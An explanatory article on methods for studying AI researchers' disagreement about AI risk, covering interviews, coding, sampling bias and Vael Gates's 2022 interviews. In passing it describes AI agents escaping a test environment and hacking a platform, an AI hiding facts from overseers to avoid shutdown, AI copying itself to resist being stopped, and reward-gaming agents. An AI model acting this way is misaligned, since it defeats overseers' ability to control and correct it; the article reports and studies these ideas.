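# How to study disagreement about AI risk among AI researchers: interviews, open questions, coding and bias

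## From what researchers say to what a study can count

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI systems threaten humanity. Some see a serious existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. Surveys have measured the extent of this disagreement for about ten years. Since 2022, several teams have studied the reasons for it through open-ended elicitation. They ask researchers to answer in their own words, in an interview or a free-text box, then sort the answers into categories and count them. How a team sorts the answers can change the result as much as the answers themselves.

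Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the work on neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about where the technology is going, but LeCun does not. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and LeCun drew opposite lessons from incidents like this one. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces them to training, in which a model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, then learns by trial and error to reach goals itself. He argues that for such a system, staying in operation and gaining control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". He thinks the behaviour could grow more severe as systems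 become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked and that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". On that view, better engineering would have prevented the incident. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun added in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no system that can rule people will suddenly appear.

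### Two arguments that studies put to researchers

Several studies ask people to react to the same two arguments. One concerns the alignment problem, which is roughly the task of giving artificial agents the aims that people mean them to have (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). According to the argument, AI systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward a stand-in for it, and an agent can do well on the stand-in without achieving the real aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells the case of an agent that earned reward for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A goal can also go wrong when circumstances change. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and in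 surroundings full of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Nobody in the dispute denies these cases, but Thorstad objects that misalignment can be minor. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned too, and more argument is needed to get from there to disaster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence that such models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what an agent does in the middle of a task, which is where the incidents of 2026 took place. Hinton accepts the point about understanding but is still worried. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce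 carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one would get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that this was not the intention. But Hinton thinks today's systems care mainly about reaching whatever goal they have, with human well-being second.

The other argument concerns instrumental incentives. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any final goal. For example, a robot with the goal of fetching coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not fetch the coffee once it was off.

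Tarsney makes this precise by assuming that an observer knows nothing about the agent's aims. The model randomly draws a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, without favouring any outcome. In one case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to rank highest, so there is a 2/3 chance that the agent does better by staying on. If each path leaves two outcomes open, the same reasoning gives no prediction. Tarsney proves that in many situations no notion of power ranks an agent's options, and concludes that the argument has some truth but limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

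Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would in fact pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for most of what Thorstad wants, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. An interviewee who replies "I don't buy it" could be rejecting any of the three claims. The alignment argument also combines separate claims when an interviewer adds "and this is dangerous", because a person may well expect small failures everywhere but no danger from them.

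### What a probability leaves out

Many surveys ask for a probability of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) puts the ends of the range at 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from LeCun. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. These figures do not all refer to the same event, since Yampolskiy's covers any existential catastrophe and Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

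Two researchers can give the same probability for the same event but hold quite different beliefs. Thorstad sets out a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with every step about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so a person's overall probability is the product of their probabilities for the six steps. The two researchers in this table are invented.

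| Step | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become feasible | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 0.9 | 0.9 |
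| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.059 | 0.059 |

A and B would both write "about 6%" in a survey. If powerful agents became feasible tomorrow, A's estimate would rise to 59%, while B's would rise only from 5.9% to 6.6%. The feasibility of such agents is therefore a crux for A, meaning a question whose answer would change A's mind on the larger dispute, but it hardly matters for B.

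A person's rating of a single statement comes closer to showing their reasons, but it still doesn't show them. Field asked people how far they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone may disagree because they think the AI would resist, or for a different reason. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, on 2 February 2022, Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, told Gates that by the time people noticed the danger, switching the systems off would do too much economic damage. He also feared a permanent dictatorship, with or without AI, and a question about AI takeover would not record that worry.

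Open questions let such reasons in, including ones the study team had not thought of. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held partly in the hope of finding ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. Open questions also reveal differences between people in the same camp. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who, like LeCun, calls talk of takeover science fiction and blames the recent incidents on bad engineering. But Jordan also rejects the steps in Hinton's argument from copying the brain to superintelligence, and regards the companies' calls for a slowdown as theatre. A survey would probably record similarly low risk estimates for LeCun and Jordan.

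### One answer on its way through a study

The price of open questions is the work of turning talk into numbers. Suppose a team wants to know why machine-learning researchers do or do not fear AI. It asks one of them whether advanced AI could escape human control, and gets this reply (the study, the speaker and all its figures are invented):

> Not really, no. We test these systems before release, and you can pull the plug if one misbehaves. I worry more about what governments will do with them. Ask me again in five years, though.

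Before the interviews, the team had to choose whom to invite. It wrote to 200 authors of conference papers, which left out engineers who do not publish. Twenty accepted. When people who respond differ in opinion from those who do not, the result is non-response bias, and it can be large. Suppose half of the 200 dismiss the risk, and 5% of them accept the invitation, compared with 15% of the others. The sample would then contain five researchers who dismiss the risk and fifteen who do not, so a view held by half of those invited would be held by only a quarter of those interviewed.

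Next, the way an interviewer asks a question affects the answer. The remark about the plug is a rebuttal if the interviewer has just described an AI that resists shutdown, but the speaker's own first thought if there was no such prompt, and the two deserve different weight. Interviewers also influence people without meaning to. Partway through their conversation, Duvenaud told Gates, "your reaction makes me feel like I'm some sort of outlier". But a good follow-up question can remove an error. When Duvenaud spoke of about 1,000 hours spent on research into AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas), Gates asked whether that meant building it or making it safe. Duvenaud had meant safety, and cut the figure to 400 or 500 hours.

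Transcribing the recording can introduce errors. On a poor line, "you can pull the plug" and "you can't pull the plug" sound nearly alike, so a transcriber who mishears one consonant can reverse the speaker's view. The transcript from Gates has several gaps marked "inaudible", and at one point it has "opening eyes" where Duvenaud almost certainly said "OpenAI", so a text search for the company would miss the passage. Bracketed summaries replace some of the personal stories, and later readers cannot code what the editor took out.

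Once the transcript is clean, the team can divide it into coding units, the pieces that receive labels. A unit may be a sentence, a whole answer or a whole interview. If each sentence is a unit, the reply has four units, and the second contains two separate reasons. The third contains the word "more", which makes sense only when read with the first, so coding it alone loses context. Larger units keep that context but can lose detail. If the team allows only one label per interview, it must leave out either the point about the plug or the point about governments.

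A code is a label that marks a piece of text as expressing a certain idea, and the codebook is the written list of codes with definitions, rules for use and examples. The team can fix its codes in advance, draw them from the text as it reads, or do some of each, as many teams do. Codes fixed in advance, such as "accepts the alignment argument" and "rejects it", make comparison with other studies easy, but neither of these fits the remark about governments. Drawing codes from the text catches that remark, but if the team adds a code at the fifteenth interview, it has to go back through the first fourteen.

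Whichever way the codes arise, the coder has to decide how far to go beyond the words.

| Words in the reply | Possible code | Said outright or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "We test these systems before release" | Testing will catch the problems | Inferred in part: the speaker mentioned tests, and did not say that they work |
| "you can pull the plug" | People can shut a system down | Outright |
| "you can pull the plug" | Rejects the instrumental-incentives argument | Inferred: the speaker may never have considered that a system could resist |
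| "I worry more about what governments will do" | Misuse is the bigger worry | Outright |
| "Ask me again in five years" | Today's systems are too weak to be dangerous | Inferred: the speaker may simply be unsure |

A rule against inference makes coders more consistent, but it loses some of what people plainly meant. Reliability is whether repeating the procedure would give the same result. Teams usually check part of it by measuring intercoder agreement, which is how closely the codes match when people code the same text separately. Validity is whether the result describes what the study claims to describe. If two coders always read "pull the plug" as a rejection of the instrumental-incentives argument, they will agree perfectly, but both may be wrong about every speaker who had never heard of that argument.

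Prevalence is the share of people or answers to which a code applies, and it depends heavily on what the team divides by. Suppose six of the twenty interviewees, or 30%, receive the code about testing. If the interviewer ran out of time and put the question about control to only twelve people, including all six, the share among those asked is 50%. If the team counts sentences instead, nine mentions in 900 sentences make 1%. Chance also adds error. Even if the twenty were a random draw from the field, a 95% interval around the 30% would run from about 15% to 52%. The fourteen who did not bring up testing have not denied that it works, since people in an open interview often leave out a topic only because the conversation went elsewhere.

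Last, the team has to decide what the count means. Writing that "three in ten AI researchers dismiss the risk because they trust testing" would overstate the findings in three ways. The sample was twenty volunteers, which is not enough to support a claim about AI researchers in general. "Dismiss" is too strong for someone who wants to be asked again in five years. "Because" is the hardest word to defend, since people can produce a reason on request for a view they reached some other way, and a team with its own view may accept reasons more readily when they fit it. Asking what would change the person's mind is a partial check. If the speaker would stay just as calm after learning that a system had passed every test and then misbehaved, their view does not depend on testing.

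The date of an interview is also part of the result. In February 2022, Duvenaud guessed that expensive AI systems able to do the intellectual work of, say, a lawyer reasonably well were five or ten years away. That is evidence of what one researcher expected nine months before the release of ChatGPT, so a coder who files it under "expects advanced AI soon" needs to record the year with it.

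## The 97 interviews of 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, including Duvenaud, about the future of AI and presented them with both arguments for its danger. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was the obvious example of a capable language model. Most of the researchers had never thought much about the world fifty years ahead. Gates often recorded a first reaction, and sometimes a second one after arguing against the first.

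### Who came, and what Gates asked

Gates found most of the interviewees by emailing strangers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the 97 were chosen at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and the other 5 were outside recommendations. The invitation, which Gates later quoted, described a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of their field. It gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks and one about the attitudes people would like their colleagues to have. It did not mention AI safety, so the topic could not attract people already worried about it or put off people tired of hearing about it.

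Other things could still affect who replied. From memory, Gates put the response rate among conference authors at usually under 5%, and thought those who replied were more likely to be "friendly, sociable people" who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the fee. At 5%, 92 interviews would take 1,840 invitations. Gates chose whom to invite at random, but most of them never took part, and nobody knows what they thought. Gates paid all the interviewees, and offered more for a separate batch of eleven interviews that included the five recommended researchers, who were mostly more senior.

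The sample was young and mostly academic. Of the interviewees, 87 of the 97 were men, 38 were PhD students and 3 were full professors. Their median age, which the team estimated from graduation dates, was 30. More than half worked in the United States and 4 worked in China.

Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. Gates (2022) described the usual order in a talk at Stanford that June. Gates began with the benefits and risks of AI and the world in fifty years, then moved to three core questions about AGI, the alignment problem and instrumental incentives. Questions about policy, colleagues and the person's own interest in safety research came later, if there was time.

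Before each core question, Gates gave a short speech. The one about AGI began with the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 and GPT-3, then listed the money, talent, competition and better hardware that might bring further progress. Gates acknowledged that progress might stall without a new approach, then asked whether and when there would be systems able to do every current job, including a chief executive's. To explain the alignment problem, Gates imagined telling a "CEO AI" to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that nobody knows how to express such wishes mathematically. To explain instrumental incentives, Gates described the same AI needing people's approval for its big plans, which it sought through a one-page memo. The AI left out certain facts because it noticed they would lead people to shut it down.

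*Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022) is the transcript of an interview with a computational neuroscientist, identified only by that code. When asked about risks at the start, the neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting, and a few minutes later rated climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war as more likely than AI to make society collapse. At minute 24, after hearing about the CEO, the neuroscientist said "I completely agree" to the alignment argument. But the reasons given were mostly about people, namely that society would never settle on one objective for such a system and that companies and governments already abuse their power. Coding this answer simply as agreement with the alignment argument would therefore leave out that the view is partly about politics.

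The reply to the memo story is even harder to label. The neuroscientist said that everything depended on the objective and called it "pretty ridiculous" to give the AI the goal of profit. The neuroscientist also agreed that simple objectives have terrible consequences in large systems, but added, "I certainly wouldn't do this". A careful reader could record this reply as accepting the argument, as objecting that nobody would design a system that way, or as both.

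### What the researchers answered

Gates did not ask everyone every question, so the denominators differ a lot. The last two rows come from an email Gates sent about five months after the interviews.

| Question | People with a recorded answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI ever exist? | 96 | 73 said at some point that it will, 30 that it won't |
| Is the alignment argument valid? | 95 | 55 said valid at some point, 58 invalid |
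| Is the instrumental-incentives argument valid? | 91 | 55 said valid at some point, 51 invalid |
| Have you heard of AI safety? | 96 | 76% yes |
| Have you heard of AI alignment? | 96 | 41% yes |
| Would you work on alignment research? | 55 | 13 might, 3 already did |
| Did you change your mind during the interview? | 58 | 24 yes |
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 82 | 42 yes |
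| Did it lead you to do anything new at work? | 82 | 12 yes |

According to the project's summary, 75% of the researchers expected AGI and 22% thought it would never come, but the two figures were counted differently. The 75% includes everyone who said at any point that AGI would come, while the 22% leaves out nine people who said "never" at one point and something else at another. Including these nine in both groups gives 75% and 31%, and excluding them from both gives 66% and 22%. Either way, far more of these researchers expected AGI than ruled it out.

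They disagreed more about the date. Of the 73 who said it would come, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers. The 32% is 23 people, or about a quarter of the 97 interviewees.

The most common reason interviewees gave for ruling out AGI was that they could not see it coming from current progress. Interviewees also told Gates that human biology or creativity is special, and that a general intelligence would need a body and perhaps a childhood. Several wanted to talk about consciousness, but Gates steered them away from it, reasoning that an AI without consciousness could be just as dangerous. That may be right, but because of the steering, a count of people who doubt AGI because they think machines cannot be conscious would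 be too low.

Researchers commonly objected to different parts of the alignment argument. Some thought developers would not design objectives that cause the problem, which amounts to denying that systems will seriously miss their designers' aims. Others thought systems would miss those aims but that this would not matter much, because testing would catch the failures, because alignment need not be perfect, or because people are not aligned with each other either and society still functions. Still others expected normal progress in AI to solve the problem, though the team warns that this label covers very varied remarks. The usual objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that nobody would design an AI's goals to produce such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

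The team also labelled remarks by 29 people that went beyond the two arguments. Seventeen of them thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this had led some people to make comparisons with nuclear war.

Thirteen researchers said they might work on alignment, but nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no often had other priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. In June 2022 Gates granted that instrumental incentives did not show up in systems at the time. Researchers who wanted to see examples in 2022 might well answer differently after the incidents of 2026, so the refusals are among the results most likely to be out of date.

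### Two majorities from one set of answers

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. Some said both, so if a team wants one verdict per person, which side has the majority depends on how the team classifies them.

| Rule for the 95 who responded | Counted for the argument | Counted against it |
|---|---|---|
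| Anyone who ever said "valid" is for it | 55 (58%) | 40 (42%) |
| Anyone who ever said "invalid" is against it | 37 (39%) | 58 (61%) |

A writer could honestly conclude from the top row that most AI researchers accept the alignment argument, or conclude the opposite from the bottom row. The team reported using the top row's rule to compare groups of researchers.

At least 18 people called the argument both valid and invalid, because 55 and 58 add up to 113, which is 18 more than the number of people who responded. If exactly 18 did, then 37 people only called it valid and 40 only called it invalid. Some people may have said neither, for example because they were unsure. Each of them would add one person to the group that said both and remove one from each group that gave only one answer. So if mixed answers get their own category, neither side has a majority.

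The result was the same for the argument about instrumental incentives. Of the 91 people who responded to it, 60% called it valid at some point and 56% called it invalid, so at least 15 did both.

Some people who said both probably accepted the half of the argument about missed aims but not the half about danger. Others thought aloud, or changed their minds when Gates replied to an objection. Labelling mistakes could also produce this pattern. Someone who talks about an argument for fifteen minutes also has more chances to say something on each side than someone who dismisses it in one, so any count of what people "ever" said depends partly on how long they talked.

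Counts like these also leave out how strongly people felt. In the June talk, Gates described the researchers as "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about alignment. Yet in the final counts, 55 people called each argument valid, and the share was slightly higher for instrumental incentives. Gates may have been wrong, since the talk drew on 86 interviews and unfinished labels. Gates may also have heard reluctance that the label "valid" doesn't show.

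### How far to trust the labels

The team called its codes tags and wrote no detailed definitions for them, so readers have to work out what a tag means from the quotations attached to it. The team admits that it developed the tags unsystematically. One person who had not done the interviews did most of the tagging, with some help and occasional corrections from Gates. Gates did not review all the tags, and nobody independently labelled the same transcripts to check whether the results would match.

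The tagging was not blinded either. The taggers could see the whole conversation, so what they knew about a researcher's views could affect how they labelled an answer. A vague reply about alignment may look like a rejection if the researcher laughed at the idea of AGI ten minutes earlier, while the same words from a worried researcher may look like agreement. This would make the link the team reports between expecting AGI and accepting the arguments look stronger. The link may still be real, since people who don't expect AGI would plausibly not worry about it.

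One check suggests that the labels are noisy even for simple facts. The team labelled each person's research field twice, once from the interview and once from their website and Google Scholar profile, and the two sets of labels did not match closely. This is partly because people describe their work differently in different places. Still, "works on computer vision" is much easier to label than "accepts the alignment argument".

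Comparisons between small groups need even more caution. The team found that people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) But it compared at least 350 pairs of traits and answers, and about 18 of 350 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Seventeen pairs passed when the team used the fields people gave in the interviews, and 26 passed when it used the fields from their profiles. The team says it would not be fair to call these results significant. The link with university rank may be real, but confirming it would require a new sample.

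Skipped questions can create a misleading pattern in the results. Gates tended not to ask about alignment research when someone thought AGI would never come or had rejected the arguments, so as not to annoy them. Among interviewees with a recorded answer to that question, 12 of the 37 who had called the alignment argument valid (32%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 13 who had responded to the argument without ever calling it valid (31%). If people with no recorded answer are included, the shares become 12 of 55 (22%) and 4 of 40 (10%), and those who accepted the argument appear about twice as likely to be interested.

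That doesn't prove that the argument makes no difference to people's interest. Gates decided whom to ask partly by how the conversation was going, so the 13 doubters who answered were probably the more patient and curious ones. The same problem affects the figures on whether people had changed their minds. The 24 who said they had were 41% of the 58 people with an answer and 25% of all 97 interviewees, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

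### An interview that argues back

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers three yes-or-no questions, including whether Gates could publish their anonymised transcripts. Of the 82 who replied, 72 agreed to publication. The 11 people in the separate batch had agreed before their interviews, bringing the number of transcripts now available to 83.

The other two questions were about the effect of the conversation. Forty-two of the 82 (51%) said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. Very few people ignored the email, so non-response is a small problem here, but the wording is a bigger one. Someone who answered "yes" could have become more sceptical, or just more interested in the subject. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. With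 so few people that gap could be chance, but it is a reason not to read the 51% as the share of people who were persuaded.

It is also hard to know how much effect the interview itself had. The email came from the person who had paid the researchers and been friendly to them for most of an hour, so "yes" was the polite answer. Impressive new AI systems had appeared in April and May, between the interviews and the email, and could have changed people's views without the interview. A comparison group would have helped, for example researchers whom Gates interviewed about AI without presenting the arguments. People's later actions also didn't fit well with what they had told Gates. None of the 12 who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research.

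Even so, half is a lot for a single conversation, and Gates did hope to change minds. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, announced the June talk as a contribution to understanding how AI researchers see the benefits and risks of their work. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) released the first eleven transcripts. In it, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and said that friendliness, knowledge of the arguments and signs of status had probably helped. In the talk, Gates said there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI" and hoped that more researchers would work on the problem. Gates and Collin Burns also ran a small study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine-learning researchers. The 28 participants preferred technical readings to philosophical ones.

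This affects what the answers are evidence of, though it doesn't make them false. When someone said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates often replied that it might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet. When someone said that humans have alignment problems too, Gates answered that most humans have far less power than such an AI would, and far more in common with each other. A researcher who then said "OK, that's valid" may have been persuaded, or may have wanted to move on. Gates could also encourage people in smaller ways, as when the neuroscientist asked why anyone would build an AI that ignored human happiness and Gates later said of the remark, "wow, ahead of the game there".

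Nine of the 30 people who said that AGI would never come also gave an estimate of when it might. The team checked four of the nine transcripts, and in those the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that these people had changed their minds during the interview. Under the generous rule, all nine count among the 75% who expected AGI, so that figure is too high as a measure of what researchers believed before Gates interviewed them.

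Gates spent the first 23 minutes of the June talk on the case for existential risk and later asked the audience the same questions, in the same words, in the online chat. Nearly everyone who typed an answer agreed with both arguments, and Gates told them that they were more agreeable than the researchers in the study, who had been split. The speech may not have caused this agreement, since people who come to a talk on AI risk are more likely to take it seriously already.

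Arguing back helps an interviewer learn why people disagree. In a questionnaire, a researcher can answer "we'll test it" without saying how. If they still give that answer after Gates has described an AI that hides information from its testers, they have to explain what kind of test they mean or give another reason. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which objections researchers raise and how they defend them, and another team later built a questionnaire from the transcripts. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how many researchers hold each objection.

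Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that openly tried to persuade researchers. Arkose (2025) reports one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, to introduce them to the risks of AI and help them get into safety research. The calls averaged 37 minutes, not much shorter than the 2022 interviews. Of those who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% said the call had sped up their involvement. But only 52% gave feedback, so about 126 of the 311 people, or 41%, are known to have said this. Like the 51% from 2022, this figure relies on what people told the organisation that had called them.

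A new team could use the published transcripts to separate opinion from persuasion better than the original tags do. They could label each person's first answer, before Gates replied to it, separately from everything after. Shares based on first answers would be closer to what people thought when asked, though those answers still came after Gates's opening speech. The team could then sort many of the 18 or more people who said both "valid" and "invalid" into those who moved towards the alignment argument, those who moved away from it, and those who accepted one half of it all along.

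## Writing a codebook for reasons about AI risk

A team that wanted to relabel Gates's transcripts would first have to write a definition of every label, which the 2022 project lacked. A good label to start with is the project's loosest, that normal progress in AI will solve the problem. *Interviews* lists it first among the common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument. A count of such remarks shows that people expected a solution, but not where they expected it to come from.

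### What an entry contains

DeCuir-Gunby, Marshall and McCulloch (2011), in *Developing and Using a Codebook for the Analysis of Interview Data*, describe how they prepared to code 145 interviews with primary-school teachers about mathematics. They cite a format that MacQueen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for teams of coders. Each entry has a name, a brief definition, a full definition, a rule for when to use the code, a rule for when not to, and examples. Coders remember the name and brief definition as they read, and look up the rest when they are unsure. The rule for when not to use a code helps them most in distinguishing similar codes, especially if it names the code to use instead.

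It helps to give each code a typical example and a borderline one, and to state how the borderline one was coded, since coders would mostly agree on the typical one anyway.

A code's name can mislead coders too. DeCuir-Gunby and her co-authors had a code called "perception-based orientation" for a certain belief about how children learn. When they tried it on real interviews, they saw that teachers who voiced ideas of this kind did not necessarily teach that way, so they changed "orientation" to "referencing". A code about AI risk called "believes alignment will be easy" has the same fault, since an interviewee may have given the first answer that came to mind. "Says alignment will be easy" is safer. The team also cut the code's long definition, which included a classroom illustration, to one sentence about a teacher who "states or alludes to a belief". The shorter definition is much easier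 to use, though two coders could still disagree about what counts as alluding.

### Splitting one vague tag

The coders had trouble with one of the teachers' codes, "teacher identity", until the team tied it to a single question, "Who am I?" The question for the 2022 tag is what will solve the alignment problem. In a study of reasons, two answers should get separate codes if different evidence would change the speaker's mind. The remarks in this table and in the entries below it are invented.

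| Code | Remark | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research solves it | "People will publish on it and crack it." | Safety research falls further behind as systems improve |
| Early failures show the fix | "The first ones will do something stupid and we'll learn." | A system behaves well until it is strong enough to do serious harm |
| Companies must fix it to sell it | "Nobody would buy it otherwise." | A misaligned system sells well |
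| Smarter AI will know what we mean | "By then it'll understand what I wanted." | A system understands an instruction and ignores it |
| Someone will solve it somehow | "We'll figure it out." | Unknown until the interviewer asks |

The last code keeps coders from guessing. If it is the most used of the five, that is a finding about how much thought people had given the question, and a reason for the next interviewer to ask "who will, and how?"

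Even five codes may be too few. The Alignment Newsletter summarises four conversations that the research group AI Impacts held with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default", including the newsletter's author. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk, and thought sudden jumps in progress relatively unlikely. People who are unconvinced by the arguments doubt that there is much of a problem, so this reason belongs under a different heading from any forecast of a solution. The view about jumps supports "Early failures show the fix", because people can learn from weak systems only if strong ones do not arrive all at once. But someone can expect gradual progress and still doubt that anyone will learn from it, so the expectation of gradual progress also needs its own code.

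Here are three of the entries in full.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Ordinary research solves it |
| Brief definition | Says that researchers will find out how to align advanced AI. |
| Full definition | The speaker predicts that research will succeed. It may be research on alignment or on AI in general. The speaker need not say when. |
| Use when | The speaker names researchers, a field or a technical advance as the source of the solution, and expects it to work. |
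| Do not use when | The speaker only recommends research. If the speaker relies on checks that hold back a faulty system, use "Testing will catch it". |
| Typical example | "Image recognition looked impossible once. They'll get there with this too." |
| Borderline example | "There are smart people on it." Do not use, unless the speaker adds that they will succeed. |

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Early failures show the fix |
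| Brief definition | Says that people will learn from the failures of weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. |
| Full definition | The speaker describes two things in order: failures that people can recover from, then a remedy that carries over to later systems. The failures may happen in a laboratory or in public. |
| Use when | The speaker mentions both the failures and the learning. |
| Do not use when | The speaker says only that progress will be slow or steady (use "Progress will be gradual"), or that checks will stop one faulty system from being released (use "Testing will catch it"). |
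| Typical example | "It'll mess up somebody's calendar before it runs a country, and we'll fix it then." |
| Borderline example | "It'll take a disaster before anyone fixes this." Use, because the speaker expects people to survive the disaster and learn from it. Record the remark as a reason for concern. |

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Companies must fix it to sell it |
| Brief definition | Says that commercial pressure will make developers solve alignment. |
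| Full definition | The speaker gives a company's interest in money, customers or reputation as the reason why it will solve the problem. |
| Use when | The speaker connects the solution to that interest. |
| Do not use when | The pressure comes from new laws (use "Governments will require a fix"), or the speaker simply trusts companies to behave well. |
| Typical example | "An assistant that ignores you is a broken product, so they'll have to get it right." |
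| Borderline example | "They'll sort it out, nobody wants to get sued." Use, because lawsuits cost money and the speaker does not mention new rules. |

Someone who had never met the team could disagree with the decision about lawsuits but could still follow it.

### What to record besides the claim

The remark about a disaster shows why a code for a claim should leave out which side the claim supports. Two researchers may both expect early failures, but one may find this reassuring while the other dreads it, much as Bengio and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the incidents of 2026. If the codebook has only a code for "early failures, so no need to worry", coders will either miss the second researcher's claim or count it as a reason not to worry.

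Each remark should get three more labels. The first records whether the person volunteered the claim, gave it when asked, or made it in reply to a counter-argument. Someone who raises commercial pressure before hearing of the alignment argument has probably thought about that pressure before. The second records how firmly the person spoke. Coders will find this hard to agree on, so the rule should rely on words such as "maybe" and "definitely" and ignore tone, which a transcript barely preserves. The third records whether the person later kept, changed or withdrew the claim.

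Suppose an interviewee, after hearing the alignment argument, says that companies will definitely solve this problem because they can't sell a product that doesn't do what people want. The interviewer replies that a system might look fine until long after the sale. The interviewee says, "Okay, then they wouldn't notice, forget that. But maybe we'd see it go wrong in small ways first, and learn from that."

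| What to record | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Companies must fix it to sell it | Early failures show the fix |
| For or against concern | Against | Against |
| Origin | Asked | After a counter-argument |
| Firmness | Firm | Hedged |
| Later | Withdrawn | Kept |

A tally of every reason people gave would count this person once under each. The table shows that the person gave up the reason they had stated firmly and ended with one they had only just thought of.

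A change of mind can also be smaller than it looks. In 2022, nine researchers said that AGI would never come but also estimated when it might. Four of them put it more than 200 years away, and only two put it within 50 years. All nine contradicted "never", but for most practical purposes the four had hardly changed their view. The coder should therefore record the claim that replaced the withdrawn one.

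Keeping these labels separate also makes the codebook shorter. With five claims and three values for each of the other four features, a coder needs 17 labels. A single code for every combination would take 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 405. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, coded 101 interviews with people in think tanks and government research units, and found that nobody could keep even 60 codes in mind. They divided the codes into two sets and read each transcript twice, and the coders' agreement improved. For interviews about AI risk, the coders could look for claims on the first reading and record the other features on the second, since they can't tell whether a claim survived until they have read the whole interview.

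### Where one remark ends and the next begins

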